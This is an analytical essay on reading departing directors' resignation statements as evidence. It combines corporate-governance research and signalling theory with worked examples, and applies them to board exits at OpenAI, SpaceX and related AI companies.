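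Two other estimates are higher. One study found that companies disclosed a disagreement in about 1.6 per cent of resignations by independent directors between 2004 and 2012. Marshall collected 278 departures over disagreements between 1994 and 2006. Eckstein and Granov divided that number by 5,553 resignations between 2001 and 2006 to get about 5 per cent, which is probably too high because Marshall's cases came from a period twice as long.

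The higher rates make the lack of open protest at AI companies more informative, but not by much. With 30 exits and a rate of 1.6 per cent, the chance of no protest would be about 62 per cent, compared with 97 per cent at a rate of one in a thousand. Even at 5 per cent, it would be about 21 per cent.

The directors who did protest had often lost a fight in the boardroom. Six directors of the pipeline company Williams resigned together in 2016 after failing to remove its chief executive. A director of the pharmacy chain Walgreens left in 2022 after the company refused to treat him as independent and kept him out of several meetings. A director of the Californian utility PG&E objected in her resignation letter to how it was carrying out a plan from the state's governor and to its choice of consultants. A company can disclose very little even when it admits to a dispute. Four directors of Bio-Rad,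 which makes laboratory equipment, cited disagreements over "executive personnel and corporate governance matters" in 2017, and the company gave no further details.

Directors also resign in protest at companies outside the S&P 500. All seven independent directors of the genetic-testing company 23andMe resigned in September 2024 and published their reasons, according to Intelligize's *Mass Resignation of 23andMe Directors Caps Year Beset by Board Drama*. They had waited months for an acceptable offer from the chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, to take the company private. In April 2025 a Harley-Davidson director wrote a five-page letter about his "grave concerns", and an SEC filing made the letter public, according to Woodruff Sawyer.

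Many of these directors left as a group. Dewally and Peck likewise found that when one outside director resigned over a conflict, another often resigned too. Leaving together probably makes a protest easier, because the company can't dismiss it as one person's grudge and the directors share the blame for the bad publicity. At an AI company with only two or three independent directors, a worried director may have nobody to leave with.

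#### Disagreements that companies did not report

Eckstein and Granov argued that companies leave some disagreements out of their filings. Their best example is Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, who left the board of its parent company, Meta, in 2022. Meta reported only that he would not stand for re-election. Reporters later wrote that he had complained to Mark Zuckerberg and the board that Meta was spending too much on virtual worlds and neglecting its main business.

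It isn't clear that Meta broke the rule, though, because the rule covers only disagreements that cause a director to leave. Every director who serves for 17 years, as Thiel did, will disagree with something. Reporters also wrote that Thiel wanted to support political candidates in that year's elections, so he could have disliked Meta's strategy for years and still have left for politics.

The second example comes from Tesla, another of Musk's companies, whose chief accounting officer, Dave Morton, resigned in 2018. Tesla did not report a conflict, but Morton reportedly felt that Musk and others had ignored what he said about the financial difficulties of taking the company private. The duty to report disagreements covers directors and not executives, so Tesla's silence may have been legal, even though investors would have liked to know about the disagreement.

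### Whether the polite reasons are true

Most directors who explain why they are leaving give a harmless reason, such as being too busy. The findings of two studies appear to conflict on whether to believe these reasons.

Dewally and Peck searched press reports for resignations by outside directors between 1990 and 2003. They had full data for 52 announcements, which covered 69 directors at 49 companies. The directors gave these reasons:

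| Reason given | Share of announcements | Group in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Other professional commitments | 33% | Busy |
| Uncooperative management | 23% | Conflict |
| None | 13% | Conflict |
| Other demands on time | 8% | Busy |
| Personal or family commitments | 6% | Busy |
| Investigation or lawsuit | 6% | Conflict |
| Health | 4% | Busy |
| Poor company performance | 4% | Conflict |
| Reducing a shareholding | 4% | Conflict |

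The researchers counted half of the announcements as conflicts. They included those in which directors gave no reason, because share prices fell by about 1 per cent on average after such announcements. Only about a quarter of all the announcements openly blamed management. That share applies only to exits that made the news, which in any year were at most 7.55 per cent of the departures the researchers could compare them with.

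Dewally and Peck looked for signs that directors who said they were leaving because they were busy were in fact protecting bad managers. They found no overpaid chief executives or inflated accounts at these companies, and investors did not mark the shares down. The directors were mostly in their mid-fifties and still working, whereas a comparison group who left without a press announcement were about ten years older and mostly retired. The researchers concluded that the directors were probably as busy as they said.

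The companies in the conflict group looked much worse. Their sales and profits had recently fallen, the chief executive was more often also the chairman, and their accounts showed signs that managers might be making the results look better than they were. Their shares beat the stock market over the six months after the resignation, and the companies changed their top executives more often. The researchers thought public criticism had forced the remaining directors to act, though the shares may have been recovering from a bad year. Seven of these companies left the stock exchange, two after filing for bankruptcy.

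Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018) were more suspicious. Their study, *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth*, is the one in which companies disclosed a disagreement in 1.6 per cent of resignations. They found that independent directors were more likely to resign when the company was about to perform badly, and that directors with better reputations were more likely to resign. The reasons directors gave were often harmless and impossible to check, which the researchers took as evidence that some directors were hiding what they expected. Share prices fell when directors resigned, but not enough to reflect the poor results that followed. The researchers thought the harmless reasons had probably misled investors. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also found that companies did worse after surprise exits.

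The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dewally and Peck had only 26 announcements that cited busyness, too few to detect a small group of directors who were hiding something. A director could also be busy because the company was in trouble. Dewally and Peck noticed that companies losing busy directors had somewhat weak results, and suggested that such companies demand more of a director's time. If Holm leaves because Tallis now holds two emergency meetings a week, "too busy" is true, but it omits the trouble at Tallis, which an investor would most want to know about. In the decision rule, that trouble raises C, the burden on her of staying.

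Neither study can show how often a stated reason is the whole reason, because nobody could question the directors when they had nothing to lose by answering. The research does suggest that the number of reported disagreements is a minimum for the true number. About a quarter of directors in the 2009 survey gave worries about liability and reputation as a reason, but such worries hardly ever appear in filings. Outright lies are probably much less common than true but incomplete statements, since a listed company takes a risk by lying but usually not by leaving something out.

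Researchers can learn more about why directors leave when they can see how those directors voted. *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, by Yang, reports that more independent directors resigned after China sharply raised the penalties for failing to catch false accounts, especially from companies with a higher risk of misreporting. Many had first voted against proposals that involved financial reporting. An investor who knew of those votes would have had a good idea why the directors left, whatever they said. American companies don't normally publish such votes, so outsiders rely much more on the directors' explanations.

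### Applying the research to AI companies

These findings apply best to SpaceX and Anthropic, which now have a share price and must report directors' exits as other listed companies do. They apply less well to OpenAI. A study like the one by Bar-Hava and colleagues would be impossible there, because OpenAI has no public share price that could fall when a director leaves and no filing to compare with later events.

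The studies also looked for financial trouble. If a director left because she feared a company's future models but gave a polite excuse, the excuse could look true because profits kept rising after she left.

Some of the reasons for silence are weaker at AI companies. A researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board because of its mission may not want to join other corporate boards, so Marshall's figure of 85 per cent would hardly worry her. She may even gain standing in her own field by speaking out. Helen Toner worked at a university research centre throughout, and she became one of the best-known critics of how AI companies govern themselves. But the ordinary reasons for leaving politely still apply fully to an investor or technology executive who expects to do business with Musk or Altman again.

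AI companies have also had too few exits for reliable averages. Dewally and Peck's sample of 52 announcements was small, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together have had fewer exits than that. Their directors also leave under unusual rules, because a trust, a foundation or one man decides who sits on the board. The research can help an outsider judge which explanations are common, but the details of a particular exit can matter more. Harrison left while working for a competitor that was also a major shareholder, during merger talks between two companies run by the same person, and few directors in any of these samples left in similar circumstances.

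## How to weigh a departing director's statement as evidence

Averages from other companies give an outsider only a starting point for judging one exit. The next step is to look closely at the director's statement. Even a short one can contain several claims that need different evidence.

Suppose Ines Holm resigns from the board of Tallis AI and writes, "I'm leaving because the managers skipped half of the safety tests on a product that could hurt people." She has made one claim about her motive, one about an event and one about a danger. Any of them could be true without the others. For instance, the managers may have skipped the tests, but Holm may have left mainly because a university offered her a post, and the product may be harmless.

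### Motives, events and dangers

| Claim | What would help to confirm it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Why she left | Messages she wrote before resigning; whether she already had another job; what else had changed that month | Proof that the managers skipped the tests |
| What happened | Test records, board minutes, the engineers' own accounts | Proof that she sincerely believes it |
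| How dangerous the product is, or how well the managers run the company | Results of the missing tests, accidents, findings by outside evaluators | Proof that she gave up her seat over it |

Holm knows more than anyone else about why she left, but nobody can check her memory of her motives, and people with several reasons tend to remember the most flattering one. She is one of several witnesses to what happened, and the test records would be better evidence than her recollection. She may know less about the danger than an outside engineer who has never met the board.

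People often confuse these claims. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the judge said that the case, like many others, came down to whom the jurors would believe. *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), written after two weeks of testimony, reports no decisive document from either side. Lawyers in such a case attack a witness's character to cast doubt on all of the witness's claims. But a habitual liar may still describe a particular meeting accurately. Honesty also doesn't prevent someone from misjudging a technical risk.

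### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and listeners can't verify it. A departing director's "I have other commitments" comes close to this. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argued that the value of such statements depends on what the speaker wants people to believe. They imagined a firm that has to give a recruit, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. If the wrong job would make her miserable, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim.

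Most departing directors want neither to mislead the public completely nor to tell it everything. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a speaker like this can convey in equilibrium, when neither speaker nor listener would gain by changing their habits alone. The speaker reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies, and listeners learn more when their interests are closer to the speaker's. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the result stands.

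Suppose the trouble at Tallis is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and investors think every level equally likely before Holm speaks. She knows the true level. To protect her colleagues, she wants investors to believe a figure 10 points lower, and she would dislike their estimate being either above or below that target. If she gave an exact figure, investors would add 10 to it, so she would subtract another 10, and so on, until investors could learn nothing from her figures.

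Investors can still learn something if Holm chooses between two vague statements. She says "all is well" when the trouble is below 70 out of 100 and "I have concerns" when it is above. Investors assume the middle of each range, 35 or 85. At exactly 70 she would like them to believe 60, which is 25 points from both, so she doesn't mind which statement she makes. Below 70 she prefers the mild one and above 70 the worrying one, so she has no reason to switch them. If she wanted to understate the trouble by 25 points or more, she would not keep to any dividing line, and investors would learn nothing from what she said.

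In this example, a loyal director would say "all is well" at more than two-thirds of the possible levels of trouble, so even mild criticism from them is a sign of serious trouble. The reverse applies to someone who wants to make the company look bad. Praise from a competitor or a dismissed director is stronger evidence than praise from the chair.

Farrell and Rabin thought sensible people who hear cheap talk start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They noted that listeners could always treat cheap talk as meaningless instead, in which case the speaker might as well babble.

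### When a costly statement is credible

A director who protests publicly may lose other board seats and face a lawsuit. These risks suggest that she means what she says, but they may not be enough to show it. Inferring sincerity from them resembles the theory of costly signalling in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which requires more than a high cost.

Spence asked how employers could identify productive workers when every applicant claims to be one. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, perhaps because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if they studied, so they take the wage of 1 instead. More productive workers end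 up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, so they study, and their education identifies them as productive even if it taught them nothing.

If education were an equal burden for more and less able workers, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it, however heavy the burden. A director's protest is likewise credible only if she would lose more by making it if it is false than if it is true.

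Suppose any director who protests gains 10 from being believed. A director with documents to support her claims loses 6 by protesting, mostly through lost board seats. One without documents loses 14, because she also risks a lawsuit she would lose. Only the director with documents gains more than she loses, so a protest is good evidence that the documents exist. The lost board seats don't help distinguish the two directors, since other companies will probably avoid both. Researchers have measured the lost seats fairly well, but the risk of exposure matters more for credibility.

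#### When something else repays the cost

The main objection is that a director may recover what she loses by protesting, through attention, damages or a job at a competitor. Spence allowed for such gains in a footnote, writing that any other returns to education should count alongside the wage. If a protest brings each director an extra 5, the one without documents gains 10 + 5 − 14 = 1, so she protests too, and outsiders can no longer tell the two apart.

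The objection is serious, though some rewards weaken a director's statement more than others. A competitor may hire her for what she knows, whether or not her accusations are true. A court awards damages only if she can prove her case, so the hope of damages attracts people with evidence more than people without it. A reward also counts against her statement only if she could have expected it when she spoke, because unexpected fame can't have been her motive.

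A reward does not have to be money. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk sued for $134 billion in damages but wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He owned a competing AI company and wanted the court to remove Sam Altman, so he could have gained a great deal without receiving any of the damages.

### A worked example with invented numbers

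An example with invented figures can show how far a statement should change an outsider's mind. Suppose 30 per cent of departing directors leave over a serious disagreement. Of those, 80 per cent make a polite statement, 15 per cent criticise the company and 5 per cent say nothing. For the other directors, the figures are 95, 1 and 4 per cent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 exits.

| What the director does | Exits with a serious disagreement | Exits without one | Chance of a serious disagreement |
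|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a polite statement | 240 | 665 | 27% |
| Criticises the company | 45 | 7 | 87% |
| Stays silent | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The last column is the number of disagreements in each row divided by all the exits in that row. After a polite statement, for example, the chance of a disagreement is 240 out of 905. This calculation is Bayes' rule, which *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) also uses to describe how a listener should learn from a signal.

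A polite statement lowers the chance that there was a serious disagreement only from 30 to 27 per cent, because directors are nearly as likely to be polite after one as without one. Of the 300 directors who had a serious disagreement, 240 still made a polite statement. Sobel uses the term "pooling" for the extreme case, in which everyone sends the same signal whatever they know. Silence raises the chance of a serious disagreement a little, but hardly enough to justify a headline about one.

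A critical statement is much more informative because it is 15 times as likely after a serious disagreement as without one, a likelihood ratio of 15. How often directors criticise the company matters much less. About 5 per cent do in the example, which is near the top of the range researchers have estimated from real companies. If criticism were ten times rarer in both groups, the ratio would still be 15, and the chance that a critical statement followed a serious disagreement would still be 87 per cent.

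The weakest assumption is that only 1 per cent of directors without a serious disagreement criticise the company. Some might do so out of spite, or because a competitor would welcome it. Suppose more than 1 per cent do, and that the extra critics would otherwise have been polite.

| Share of directors without a serious disagreement who criticise the company | Chance of a serious disagreement after a critical statement |
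|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 39% |

If 5 per cent of directors without a real grievance opportunistically make critical statements, a critical statement is only slightly more likely than not to reflect a real grievance. Directors with real grievances become less believable, even though they behave exactly as before. The chance that a director who makes a polite statement has a real grievance barely changes, at about 27 per cent.

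Even the 87 per cent is only the chance that a serious disagreement took place, not that the director was right.

### An ordered list of checks

An outsider can improve on these invented averages by examining the statement itself. It helps to check first whether the claim is specific, then how it compares with documents, and then what motives the director may have. Nobody can compare a vague claim with documents, and documents are usually easier to judge than motives.

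1. Specificity. "The managers skipped 12 of 24 tests in March" could turn out to be plainly false, whereas "the culture has changed" hardly could. A director without evidence therefore takes a bigger risk by being specific, which is the kind of cost that makes a statement credible.
2. Documents. The best ones date from before anybody expected a dispute. Somebody usually chose which ones to publish, so it's worth asking what the rest of the conversation contained.
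3. Sworn testimony. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, with situations in which they can withhold information but not lie. Testimony is in between, because lying under oath is a crime but proving that a witness lied is hard. Witnesses can also forget, answer only the exact question, or sincerely believe something false.
4. Independent witnesses. In the invented example, a second critic who reached her view separately would raise the chance of a serious disagreement from 87 to 99 per cent. If she is repeating what the first critic told her, it would stay close to 87.
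5. Timing. The supposed cause should come before the exit and should have changed recently. Several things usually happen in any given month, though, so timing is better at ruling explanations out than at choosing between those that remain.
6. Interests. List what the speaker gains or loses if people believe the statement, including shares, lawsuits, friendships and future jobs. A statement that harms its speaker's interests deserves extra weight.
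7. Consistency over time. A director who adds details once she is free to speak hasn't contradicted herself. One who replaces her original reason with another has some explaining to do. Perfect consistency isn't proof either, since people can repeat a mistake for years.
8. Who has stayed silent. Find the people who were in the room and haven't spoken, and ask what keeps them quiet. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, but will earn more if the firm hires her before she tells it. Her refusal to answer isn't a hint about either task. A former director who declines to comment may likewise have the same reasons for silence whether or not there was a scandal.

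A good document can outweigh everything else on the list. A suspicious interest usually isn't decisive by itself, since a director who wants to damage Tallis may also have an accurate copy of its test records.

### Why sincere directors can be wrong about risk

Musk is an example of a director who was apparently sincere but badly wrong. When he left OpenAI in 2018, he apparently believed that only Tesla could give it any hope against Google. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). That valuation shows that the company could compete, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI has served its mission.

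Directors can also overestimate the danger, and those who resign over it are likely to be the ones with the highest estimates. Suppose the five directors of Tallis estimate the chance of a serious accident at 2, 5, 10, 13 and 20 per cent. The average is 10, which happens to be correct. Holm resigns and publishes her estimate of 20 per cent. She is sincere, but her figure is twice the true one, and outsiders have heard only from her.

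The company's reassurance has the opposite fault. After Holm leaves, the average estimate among the remaining directors is 7.5 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new. If they then announce that the board is united and confident, they too are sincere. An outsider would learn more from all five estimates, or from the test results behind them, than from either statement.

It can take longer than people expect to find out whether a director was right. If Holm warned of a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year and was right, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of ten years without one, and her critics would call her an alarmist during those years. Outsiders therefore need evidence that arrives sooner, such as near misses, results from independent evaluators, or her record on smaller predictions about the same systems.

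### Checking three directors and the companies' replies

#### Musk in 2018

Musk's stated reason for leaving OpenAI's board, the conflict with Tesla, was specific and true but incomplete. Documents and sworn testimony both point to a struggle for control that he didn't mention. Ilya Sutskever testified that he had admired Musk at first, but that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Altman testified that when the other founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk replied that it might pass to his children. Sutskever's testimony is probably more reliable than Altman's because he wasn't defending himself in the case, though his stake in OpenAI gave him an interest in the outcome.

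Musk's conduct also makes his stated reason for leaving less credible. A director who leaves because of a conflict of interest should stop hearing the other company's plans. OpenAI's lawyers presented messages that appeared to show Shivon Zilis, then a director, keeping Musk informed of OpenAI's decisions after he left, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Other messages suggested that he had tried to recruit OpenAI's staff before he left. If the lawyers read the messages correctly, his departure did much less to resolve the conflict than the announcement implied.

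OpenAI has been no more consistent, since it gave a very different account once it had a lawsuit to fight. The later account is supported by good documents, so it deserves more weight despite its timing. Altman's explanation in court was weaker. He attributed Musk's exit, along with the later disputes, to jealousy as OpenAI became more successful. Jealousy might help explain the lawsuit, but it can't easily explain why Musk left in February 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit short of money and more than four years away from releasing ChatGPT.

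#### Toner from 2023 to 2026

Helen Toner's account has been largely consistent, and she repeated her main claims under oath. She testified that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". This helps explain why they struggled to give the public a reason in 2023. It also makes the accusation harder to test, because a single example can't prove or disprove a pattern. The only practical approach is to check each example separately, and some of hers are better supported than others.

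Mira Murati's testimony about a safety review, which Dupré reported, gives Toner's account some independent support. Tasha McCauley is a less independent source because she sat on the same board as Toner and read the same memo. An equally detailed account from Adam D'Angelo would be especially valuable. He voted with Toner and McCauley and then kept serving alongside Altman, so he could compare the periods before and after the vote.

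When Toner voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, she owned no OpenAI shares, risked her board seat, and had little reason to expect that the crisis would make her a popular speaker. The public attention she has gained since then is a stronger reason to doubt her later interviews, when she knew that people wanted to hear her. But her central explanation hardly changed between the vote and those interviews, so attention doesn't seem to have shaped it much. One bad experience at OpenAI, however accurately she describes it, can't establish her broader view that AI companies can't govern themselves.

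OpenAI's most useful reply to her was about the age of the model behind ChatGPT, and it was specific enough for anyone to check. Altman's replies were mostly general. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," which describes his character but doesn't address what he told the board. His lawyers accused Musk's lawyer of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. But some of Altman's former colleagues had by then testified under oath, and sworn testimony is evidence, though it can be wrong.

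Altman also has a problem with consistency. Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI, and Altman acknowledged in court that he had an indirect stake through an investment by the start-up incubator Y Combinator. He may not have thought of an indirect stake as equity, but a more precise answer in 2023 would have avoided the question. OpenAI could strengthen its case most by publishing the full WilmerHale review.

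#### Harrison in 2026

The reports of Donald Harrison's exit from SpaceX contain no statement from him, so outsiders have only other people's accounts of his motive. Musk attributed the exit to too many conflicts with Alphabet but didn't specify them. Nobody has testified, and no independent witness has come forward.

Harrison's silence reveals little, because he would have good reasons to stay quiet whether or not he had criticisms. He still works for Google, which owned 6.11 per cent of SpaceX at the end of 2025. That stake would be worth $122 billion at the $2 trillion valuation SpaceX hoped to exceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026). SpaceX's shares later fell enough to hurt Alphabet's results, Hindustan Times reported. An Alphabet executive who criticised SpaceX at that point could have cost his employer much more money.

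SpaceX's formal denial of a disagreement deserves more weight than an ordinary polite statement, because a listed company can get into legal trouble for a false filing. If that risk halved the chance of a polite statement after a serious disagreement, from 80 to 40 per cent, the chance of a disagreement in the invented example would fall from 30 to about 15 per cent instead of 27. But the denial covers only what SpaceX's executives knew. The denial is a little like the diploma in a doctor's office, one of Sobel's examples of a signal. Doctors face large penalties for misrepresenting their qualifications, so patients can assume the diploma is genuine, but doctors don't have to display every diploma they have.

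The timing of Harrison's resignation fits more than one explanation. Harrison resigned the day after the American midterm elections, shortly after Alphabet's results and during the review of a possible merger with Tesla. There is no evidence that the election played a part. The merger is a more plausible reason, partly because Harrison would have had to deal with any conflict soon. Some of those involved wanted to announce a deal by the middle of 2027 so that it could close under the current administration.

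SpaceX's earlier statements also point towards the merger. Before the share offering, its board considered whether Google's investment and business ties compromised Harrison's independence, according to Business Reporter, and still listed him as independent. SpaceX already owned xAI by then, so competition between Grok and Gemini wasn't new in November. Listing him as independent didn't rule out conflicts, because a director can be independent of SpaceX's managers while working for one of its competitors. But if SpaceX was comfortable with his ties to Google in May and Musk thought there were too many conflicts by November, something had probably changed, and the merger review is the most obvious change.
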